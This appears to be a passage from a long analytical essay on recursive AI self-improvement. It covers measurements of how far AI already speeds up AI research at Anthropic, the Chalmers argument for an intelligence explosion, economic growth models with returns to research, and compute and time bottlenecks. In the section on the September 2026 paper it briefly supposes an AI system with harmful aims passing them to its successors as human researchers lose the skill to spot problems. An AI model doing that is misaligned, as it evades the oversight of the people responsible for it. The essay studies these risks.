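A company can avoid some of these problems because its models are only part of the loop. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) treats recursive self-improvement as a property of the whole research system, including the staff, computers and tests. For example, a model might write a better filter for training data, engineers might check and use it, and the next model might then be better at writing filters. The loop can also run through several companies if one uses tools that another has improved. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, think it plausible that models already help in this way by producing and selecting training data for their successors. They add that the automation of AI research by AI "has only just begun".

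The wider definition fits how companies work, but it also includes engineers using computers to design better computers, which they have done for decades. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes an October 2026 event held by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. His working group had to list the conditions under which companies should go ahead with recursive self-improvement, but soon found that its members disagreed about what it was. He writes that it seems to be happening already if the term covers cases where people still do some of the steps. If people only have to supply hardware and approve each proposal, they may end up approving things they no longer understand.

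### Four degrees of automation

It is more useful to ask how much of the work AI does than whether the loop exists. There are roughly four degrees:

- AI writes code that people have asked for.
- AI runs experiments towards a goal that people have set, which includes writing the code, testing it and deciding what to try next.
- AI chooses the research: which questions are worth asking, which results to trust and when to give up.
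- AI builds its successor unaided.

A compiler that compiles itself does not reach even the first degree. Compilers translate code into instructions that a processor can run, and many are written in the language they translate. If programmers add a trick that makes compiled programs run faster, they can recompile the compiler with it, and the compiler will run faster too. Repeating the process after that produces an identical compiler every time, because people have to think of each new trick. The Darwin Gödel Machine reaches the second degree, since it writes changes and tests them against a goal it did not choose. A model that writes most of a company's code may be only at the first degree.

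These degrees describe how little people do, not whether the improvement is recursive. Conitzer asked a commercially available AI system to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. It did so without further instructions, and when he asked it to improve the result, it tried various changes with some success. In a sense, this was AI building AI unaided. But the new model was far less capable than the system that made it, partly because an ordinary user gets so little computing power, so it could not continue the process. Conversely, AI that only writes code could speed up research enough to produce a better model sooner, and that would be recursive even if people made every decision.

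### Writing code

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). In May 2026, the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic released its programming tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic counted only lines it could attribute to Claude. It thinks the true share is higher, because its records have gaps and automatic tools produced some of the other lines.

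Another of the company's figures supports this. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If people had typed all of the remaining fifth by hand, each would have written up to 1.6 times as much code per day as the typical engineer merged per day in 2024. That seems unlikely, because engineers now spend much of their time directing Claude and reviewing its work.

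Neither figure measures how much faster AI is improving. A line of code for a billing page counts as much as a line that trains a model, and a long program may be no better than a short one. Anthropic writes that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", and that reviewing all the new code has become a bottleneck. In March it asked 130 people on its research teams to compare their output using its model Mythos Preview with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has found that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

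Anthropic also measured how often Claude Code completed a task without correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the rate reached 76 per cent in May, 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and it might share some of the blind spots of the model that did the work. That would affect the 76 per cent figure more than the 50-point rise, unless the judging also changed.

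### Running experiments

Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Speeding up training code is close to what recursive self-improvement would require, because it lets a company run more experiments. However, the result depends heavily on how inefficient the code was initially, and engineers have already worked hard on the code that trains the largest models. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speed-up of real training.

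In a more ambitious trial, agents running on Claude worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured how much of the gap the agents closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 combined hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. The agents designed all their experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The agents also had around ten times as many working hours as two people have in a week, though this may not matter much to a company that can run thousands of agents at once.

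METR's "time horizons" are the most widely used outside measure of how much work AI can do alone. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR first built them from three sets of tasks, ranging from steps that take a programmer a few seconds to research problems on which experts can spend eight hours. METR rated each task's difficulty by how long it took a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. A twelve-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the model can work reliably for twelve hours, or that it takes that long to finish.

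Anthropic cites horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. It says the trend is accelerating, with horizons now doubling about every four months instead of every seven. Across these three models, however, the doubling time lengthened from about two months and three weeks in the first year to about four months in the second. Three models from one company are too few to establish a slowdown, but any evidence of acceleration has to come from the longer series.

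METR can no longer measure the best models this way. It estimated that Mythos Preview's time horizon was "at least" 16 hours, which it described as the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. If a model solves nearly all the tasks, METR cannot tell whether the model's horizon is 20 hours or 200. Writing longer tasks is expensive, because METR has to find out how long skilled people take to do them.

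The tasks also leave out much of what researchers do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) contrasts training a small language model with coordinating five projects at once, across a million lines of code, when nobody has defined success. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* objects more broadly that success on tests may not reflect how much of the work companies have automated. It suggests tracking how researchers spend their time and what share of the research budget goes to capital such as computers.

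### Choosing the research

Anthropic tried to measure judgement as well. From real sessions in early 2026, it picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then decided whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent.

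The researchers were bound to do badly in this contest, because Anthropic chose moments when they had made a mistake. When it repeated the test at 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If good and bad choices were equally common, a model that won 64 per cent of the first set, as Mythos Preview did, and 20 per cent of the second would win about 42 per cent overall, but nobody knows the real proportions. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative than either number, since every model faced the same moments, although it reflects how well the models recover from mistakes rather than how well they choose a research project.

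Scientists rarely use Claude to come up with ideas and hypotheses. In November, IT Home, a Chinese technology site, reported an Anthropic study of about 207,000 research sessions from August and September, covering every field from medicine to the humanities. Coming up with ideas and hypotheses made up 4.2 per cent of all sessions and only 2.1 per cent of those in Claude Code, though researchers spend about 7.1 per cent of their time on it. Data analysis made up 33.7 per cent of all sessions and 48.1 per cent of those in Claude Code, compared with 27.6 per cent of researchers' time. These figures measure what scientists delegate, which is only indirect evidence of what Claude could do. Scientists may keep the ideas for themselves because they enjoy having them.

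Anthropic accepts that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals, but argues that this may matter less than it seems. It says most progress in AI comes from many small steps, and that a researcher who spends all day choosing directions while Claude does the rest can get far more done. That seems right, but as people do fewer of the steps themselves, the outcome depends more on how well they make the remaining choices.

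### How much of the work Claude "leads"

Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to *AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026). Claude did at least large chunks of the work in more than 90 per cent of that research and development, but it was fully autonomous in none of the areas Anthropic measured. At any given time in August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform.

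Anthropic took its scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. Epoch AI had listed more than sixty tasks that people do at leading AI companies, such as watching a training run for problems, and rated AI's role in each from 0 to 5. At level 2, AI speeds up parts of a task. At level 3, it does large chunks of the task under close direction. At level 4, called "leads", it does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result. At level 5, AI needs little or no human involvement. Epoch AI called its ratings "quite subjective" and invited people to find better ones.

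In ordinary English, the person who "leads" a project decides what it is for, but a level 4 task starts with someone else's request. Claude could therefore lead a quarter of the research without choosing any of it. Full autonomy is much more demanding. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, the system would have to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use.

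Anthropic worked out the shares from Slack messages and other internal records, and called the index a prototype. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. Even if the index were perfectly accurate, we could not calculate from it how much faster the research goes. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, the research would take 74 per cent as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. If Claude also halved the time for everything else, the speed-up would be about 2.7 times, but the index would still be 26 per cent.

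### Whether AI has quickened the pace

Tom's Hardware pointed out that none of the company's June figures separated the effect of AI on progress from the effects of more computing power, more data and research by people. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

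METR published a much more thorough estimate on 5 November, after working with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Its researchers interviewed staff and saw internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own index of test scores, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other sources of error, METR widened the range to between 1.3 and 3. Growth in computing power did not explain the change, and METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that share.

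METR's estimates are the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up the development of AI, though by somewhat less than double. Its central estimates are that the pace rose to 1.9 times its earlier level and that AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, which means AI sped up the work by a factor of about 1.7. This does not contradict what Anthropic said in August, because Anthropic compared its research with what it would be without AI, while METR compared it with an earlier period in which researchers already had some help from AI.

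METR listed several reasons to doubt the estimate. The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may have improved more on those than on other work. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration. But the estimate could be too low for the near future if Anthropic automates more of its research. Staff gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls, with some saying they thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. If they were right about their own tasks, most of that gain did not carry through to the finished model.

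Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the report, and METR said Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to verify. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, but a company preparing to sell shares also benefits from a report that it is moving quickly. The result is more credible because METR is independent and its staff had not expected it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that one well-known researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for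 the year.

People at METR and Anthropic have not settled what the result means under Anthropic's safety policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks, based on her colleagues' report, that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold the policy calls "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a report on where Anthropic stands in relation to the policy.

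Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, though its analysis of bottlenecks is among the parts that Anthropic removed. It also found that AI still helps mainly as an assistant, but saw signs that autonomous contributions could soon matter more. If the pace doubled once and then held steady, new models would arrive sooner, but there would be no explosion. To tell whether the gains are compounding, researchers would have to measure whether each generation of models adds more to the pace than the one before.

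The published estimates cannot yet show that. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in September and at about 1.7 in a later document, and METR's figure is 1.9. The last increase came from adding unreleased models to the data, so these figures don't establish a rising trend. METR's estimate also covers only about one year. Burtsev argues that detecting a self-amplifying loop requires measurements over successive development cycles, because progress can be fast without such a loop, and a loop can at first be too slow to notice.

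## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could outdo people at designing machines. The philosopher David Chalmers broke that inference into steps that people can accept or reject one at a time. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then gave three premises:

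- There will be AI before long.
- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

If all three are true, there will be AI++ before too long. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. His argument is therefore much more modest than what company leaders said in 2026, because someone could accept every premise and expect superintelligence in 2300. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) concluded that AI++ might be likely but would not come within the lifetime of anyone then alive.

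Chalmers added "absent defeaters" to each premise. A defeater is something that stops people or machines from using an ability they have, such as a natural disaster or a decision not to build the next machine. Even without defeaters, the third premise would be false if AI+ systems couldn't work out how to design anything much better.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk, complained on the website of IEET, a technology think tank, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's paper does define them, but only by comparison with people and mice, so the argument still seems to need a single scale of intelligence. Chalmers answers that it needs only some ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as skill at AI research.

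Researchers have long disagreed about whether the argument for an intelligence explosion works. In a 2017 survey of people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, 29 per cent thought it likely or quite likely that the argument was broadly correct, and 50 per cent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

### Whether people can build human-level AI

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to copy its workings on a computer, and the copy would be as intelligent as the original. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without planning, so engineers, who do plan, should be able to produce it too.

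Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves objected in 2011 that understanding intelligence would take far longer than Kurzweil expected. They described a "complexity brake", in which progress slows because the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to learn anything further. Kurzweil replied that the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, so the design of the brain can't be as complicated as Allen feared. This reply is weak because a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand.

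Developers have since found a better reply. They don't need to understand the brain, because training produces capable models whose workings nobody can fully explain. This does not prove that training will reach human-level AI in every respect, but it removes the main reason for thinking that neuroscience has to come first. The first premise is now hard to deny on a timescale of centuries. The complexity brake could still apply to AI research itself, which would weaken the third premise.

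### From human-level AI to AI+

The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers argues that they will probably use a method they can extend. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents cannot extend that method to get a child cleverer than anyone who has ever lived. Developers can usually extend machine learning by training a larger model for longer or improving the training method.

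Genewein and colleagues estimate that over the last decade, the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5 times a year, spending on hardware about 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms about 3 times. Together, these multiply effective computing power by about 11 each year, which they round down to 10. Another decade at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. Even if spending stopped growing, they expect the cost of running a given AI workload to fall at least fourfold each year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost less than $1,000 in ten years. They don't claim that the trends will last that long, and a more capable system might need much more computing power. But a company that had just built human-level AI could probably still improve it through at least one of cheaper hardware, higher spending or more efficient algorithms.

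A common objection to forecasts of this kind is that fast hardware is useless without the right software. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg accepted in 2010 that software might be what holds AI back, but argued that this would make the transition more abrupt as well as later. The longer the software takes to develop, the cheaper hardware will be by then, and the more copies of the AI people can run straight away.

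A version of this applies even if developers have no spare hardware, because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that if AI were as good as an expert and cost about as much to run as today's systems, a single leading company would already have enough chips to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The paper has 22 authors, including Hinton, Bengio, Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

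François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in 2017 that a better mind alone would not cause an intelligence explosion, because intelligence depends on its environment. People think with the help of bodies, language, tools and a civilisation that took thousands of years to build, and he noted that those with exceptionally high IQs rarely solve exceptional problems. A superhuman brain in the same surroundings would soon be limited by them. He added that science already improves itself, since its discoveries give scientists better tools, but that it progresses at a roughly steady rate despite using exponentially more people and money.

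Yudkowsky replied that people and chimpanzees have lived in the same world and done very different things with it. An AI system also wouldn't have to rebuild civilisation, because it can learn from most of what people have written. I think this answers the claim that environments cap intelligence near the human level, but not the part of Chollet's case that matters most for AI research. The environment in AI research consists largely of chips and experiments, and even a brilliant researcher has to wait for an experiment to finish.

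### From AI+ to AI++

Chalmers supports the third premise by imagining a machine slightly more intelligent than any person. It can design a machine that people could not. If each new machine is more intelligent than the last by a similar proportion, the series eventually passes any given level of intelligence. The argument fails if the gains shrink quickly enough, but Chalmers thought they would be more likely to grow, because small differences in ability between people already lead to large differences in what they design. For example, Alan Turing helped invent the computer, while most people design nothing of importance.

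The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this step in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He objects that the difference between Turing and other people is a very local observation, and that it is little evidence about machines many steps beyond both. In most fields, good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. For example, the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

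However, the fact that ideas get harder to find does not by itself rule out an explosion. According to the same figures, research effort on chips doubled a little over four times in about forty years, while the number of transistors doubled about twenty times. Economists call the ratio between the two the returns to research, or *r*, which is the number of times a technology's level doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For chips, *r* was nearly 5. If chips had been able to do the research themselves, each doubling of the technology would have supplied far more extra effort than the next doubling required. For the productivity of the whole US economy, Bloom and his colleagues' figures imply an *r* of only about a third.

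Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance, in chess for example. This is a serious objection to treating computing power as a measure of intelligence. It is less serious for the feedback argument, which depends on how much research speeds up as systems improve, however their performance is scored. A modest rise in a test score might speed up research a great deal or hardly at all.

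AI++ could also arrive without an explosion. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to systems more capable than large organisations of people: more computing power, a new approach to AI, large groups of AI systems working together, and recursive improvement. Several could operate at once, and only the last requires each improvement to help produce the next. Physical limits could also end an explosion after it had begun. The inventor Jeff Hawkins says that a self-improving computer would end up in the same place as other computers, only "a bit faster". That follows only if the limit is close, and nobody has shown that human brains are near the physical limits of intelligence.

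### The growth model

To find out whether the gains would shrink, we have to compare how fast AI research gets harder with how fast the researchers multiply. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling *A* halves the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Let *L* be the amount of research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a formula that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for innovation in general. With a constant *k* to set the units, it is:

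d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

The number λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make it only 1.41 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate, *k* × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β). If β is 0.5, each doubling of *A* takes the same staff 41 per cent longer than the one before.

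With a fixed human staff, growth therefore always slows. If the first doubling takes 12 months and β is 0.5, ten doublings take about 75 years.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. *L* then rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(λ−β). The growth rate increases only if λ is greater than β, which in this model means that *r* = λ/β is greater than 1. If *r* is exactly 1, the extra researchers offset the extra difficulty and the growth rate stays constant.

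The table shows what happens when β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months. After ten doublings, the software is 1,024 times as efficient as it was at the start.

| λ | *r* | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 22 months | 167 months |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 12 months | 120 months |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 6 months | 90 months |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 16 days | 40 months |

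Progress speeds up only gradually when *r* is slightly above 1. If *r* is 1.2, the tenth doubling still takes about six months, and the pace of progress takes more than 13 years to rise tenfold. By then the software would be ten billion times as efficient as at the start, so it might well have reached some limit first. If *r* is 2.0, the pace rises tenfold in about three years, when the software is only a hundred times as efficient as at the start.

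Automation still matters when *r* is below 1. At an *r* of 0.8, ten doublings take about 14 years, compared with 75 years for a fixed human staff. This comparison overstates the advantage of automation, because companies add staff over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the leading companies have been doubling or tripling their headcount every year.

The model also shows that people can disagree about an explosion because they define it differently. Cunningham and colleagues use the term for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues use it for years of progress compressed into months or less. In the third row of the table, *A* reaches infinity after about 15 years, but for most of that time progress is too slow to meet Chan and colleagues' definition.

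### Estimates of the returns to research

No company has yet handed all its research to AI, so economists estimate *r* from the period when people did the work. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, used this method and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI, as Chan and colleagues report. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, used a middle value of 1.2 but a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both progress that fades and progress that would seem very sudden.

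Cunningham and colleagues calculate that *r* is 1. They assume that software efficiency has tripled each year, and that staff and computing power for experiments have roughly tripled each year too. The result depends heavily on the figure for efficiency. They cite one estimate that efficiency has grown tenfold each year, which would make *r* about 2.1 with the same growth in staff and computing power. They also cite an estimate for small models that efficiency has grown by a factor of 1.5 each year, which would make *r* about 0.4.

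Algorithmic efficiency is hard to measure because nobody observes it directly. Researchers usually estimate how much extra computing power alone should have improved models, and attribute the rest of the improvement to better algorithms. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version, in which ability equals computing power multiplied by either *A*, the quality of the algorithms, or computing power, whichever is smaller. Better algorithms then help only until *A* catches up with computing power. Beyond that point, automated researchers could keep inventing better algorithms without making any model more capable until someone supplied more chips.

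Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else limited progress, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. This acceleration is much faster than in the table for similar values of *r*, because the speed also depends on how fast progress is at the start and on the difference between λ and β. We can therefore infer from an estimate of *r* alone whether progress would accelerate, but not whether the acceleration would take months or decades to become obvious.

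### Chips, experiments and parallel work

The model treats AI researchers as if they could do their work without anything else growing. In fact they need chips to test their ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the economists' version of this objection. It uses a standard formula in which a parameter called ρ measures how easily one input can replace another. With equal weights, and with both labour *L* and computing power *K* set to 1 today, the pace of progress is:

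(½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, neither input can fully make up for a lack of the other. If *L* grows without limit while *K* stays at 1, the first term disappears and the pace approaches (½)^(1/ρ). That limit is 32 times today's pace for ρ = −0.2, close to Forethought's figure of about 30, but only twice today's pace for ρ = −1.

A ceiling of 30 would rule out infinite growth, but it would still allow a year's progress in 12 days. We therefore need the value of ρ to know whether chips would prevent an explosion in any sense that matters, and attempts to measure it have been inconclusive. The limited data suggest that an explosion driven by software alone is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear whether they have to. Small experiments may be a poor guide to large models, but researchers already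 use them to make some predictions and might be able to predict more with better methods.

Even with plenty of chips, a million researchers may not be able to work usefully at the same time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two teams that have the same idea contribute only one. The standard model partly accounts for this, since λ can be less than 1, but it still assumes that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, no matter how many there already are. Progress could then be arbitrarily fast, given enough researchers. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to make changes, test them and learn from the results before making more.

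Trammell's alternative is that progress is limited by either the number of researchers or the technology for dividing up their work and combining the results, whichever is scarcer. If that technology improves as fast as the number of researchers grows, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than AI software, an explosion happens later. If it improves more slowly than the software, automation might raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Copies of an AI model are easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share their records instantly. But they tend to make the same mistakes, and Trammell notes that a hundred Einsteins might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

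He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to see when extra agents stop helping. This would provide much better evidence than the history of human research, because nobody has ever increased the number of human researchers a thousandfold in a year.

Time may be the hardest of these limits to avoid. The largest training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth cannot become infinite unless the time each feedback loop takes rapidly approaches zero. The last row of the table does not meet this condition if every improvement requires a new training run, because its tenth doubling takes only 16 days, which is too short for a three-month run. Developers could partly avoid the problem by repeatedly improving a model they have already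 trained, but nobody knows how much improvement this allows.

Burtsev shows that a long feedback loop slows an explosion even when the feedback is strong. He calculates how many further gains each gain leads to, after allowing for the increasing difficulty of research. This number is much like the reproduction number of an infection. If it is 2 and each cycle takes six months, the extra progress can double at most once every six months, however many researchers work on it. The number can also fall back below 1 as a method approaches its limits, so an explosion could start and then stop. Several companies that learn from each other can together push the number above 1 when none of them would alone, so measurements inside a single company could miss this.

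Some work may also resist automation. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) found that this need not prevent an explosion if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. Their model includes research on hardware as well as software, and an economy that spends part of its extra output on more research. In one simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of research in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. This is a useful answer to the claim that a single bottleneck must stop an explosion, but the result depends on the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured which tasks will be hard to automate.

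### Whether the feedback already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues use their model to ask whether AI progress would now keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. This is a stricter test than whether AI speeds up research, because a speed-up can fade.

They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. From past models, they estimate that a 1 per cent gain in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. With *r* equal to 1, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research at least 15 per cent more productive.

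The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released with Claude Code, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Even if Anthropic's staff were right that AI later made them four times as productive, and all of that gain came from those 16 points, each point would have raised their productivity by only about 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

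However, the threshold depends on *r*. If *r* were 1.9, the top of Epoch AI's range, each point would have to add only about 8 per cent, so the figure of 9 per cent would pass. If AI made the staff only twice as productive, each point would have added about 4 per cent, which fails the test at either value of *r*. Each new point also probably helps research more than earlier ones did, so the average may understate the effect of recent points. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for researchers than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

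Two of them, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, called the calculation "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR's November finding that Anthropic's pace of progress nearly doubled does not refute the calculation, since feedback below the threshold can also speed up progress. Some forecasters have nevertheless become more confident in an intelligence explosion. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper from the same month, cites an AI Futures Project update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

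Acceleration might also affect only some kinds of AI work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power needed for that process to zero, the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt". They think AI is more likely to improve work that it can check quickly, such as making code run faster, than to find new ways of learning. AI systems could therefore become extraordinarily good at mathematics and programming while the rest of the economy changed slowly, unless one of their discoveries proved more widely useful.

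They also list politics among the barriers. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Chalmers would call such opposition a defeater, because it stops people from using their ability to build better machines but doesn't remove that ability.

### The September 2026 paper

Chan and colleagues agree that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold, but write that newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it is not independent confirmation. They also argue that governments would have to prepare while the evidence is still poor, before they knew whether an explosion was coming, because progress during one would outrun ordinary lawmaking. That can be sensible even if an explosion is fairly unlikely, as long as the burden of preparing is small compared with the harm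 it might prevent.

Chan and colleagues describe three dangers. First, threats might grow faster than defences. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one at a time. Second, people who no longer did the research might lose the skill to notice problems in it, and a system with harmful aims could pass them on to its successors. Third, a company or state with a small lead might turn it into a decisive one. Chan and colleagues grant that even superhuman AI might not transform technology quickly, since people would still have to run physical experiments and build supply chains.

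They ask governments to find out how far companies have automated their research, to develop ways of slowing or limiting it, and to prepare for the effects. Companies would report how they divide their research budgets between staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. This seems the most useful of the proposals, because the figures would help economists estimate *r* and how much a shortage of chips would slow research. Outsiders have almost no data on how much companies spend on chips for running AI researchers.

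Pachocki and Clark work for companies that gain if investors believe in an intelligence explosion, but the rules they propose would restrict those companies, and most of their co-authors work elsewhere. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that governments could misuse such rules. A badly designed rule might let a government slow down every company except the one it favours.

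## How the idea reached technology companies

The idea of the singularity reached technology companies partly through the Extropians, a small movement that hoped technology would free people from ageing, death and most other natural limits. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, the philosopher Max More first published the journal *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute with Tom Bell in 1990. The institute started a mailing list in 1991 and called it its most popular service. More meant "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, and in *The Extropian Principles* (1998) he defined it as a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. The Observer (1995) reported on a group of Extropians in Culver City, California, and described the movement as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians.

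The singularity was only one of the extropians' interests. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Krieger, Forste and colleagues, lists "What is the Singularity?" as number 24, after questions on nanotechnology and on freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them.

In 1991, an Extropian who wrote as Mark Plus coined the word "Singularitarian" for anyone who believed in the concept of a singularity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had first encountered the idea in an afterword by Vinge, later asked him for the word and redefined it to mean an activist who works to bring the singularity about. Yudkowsky was 17 when he advised other Extropians, in a message from November 1996, not to mention their own name unless they had to, because "we are packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon".

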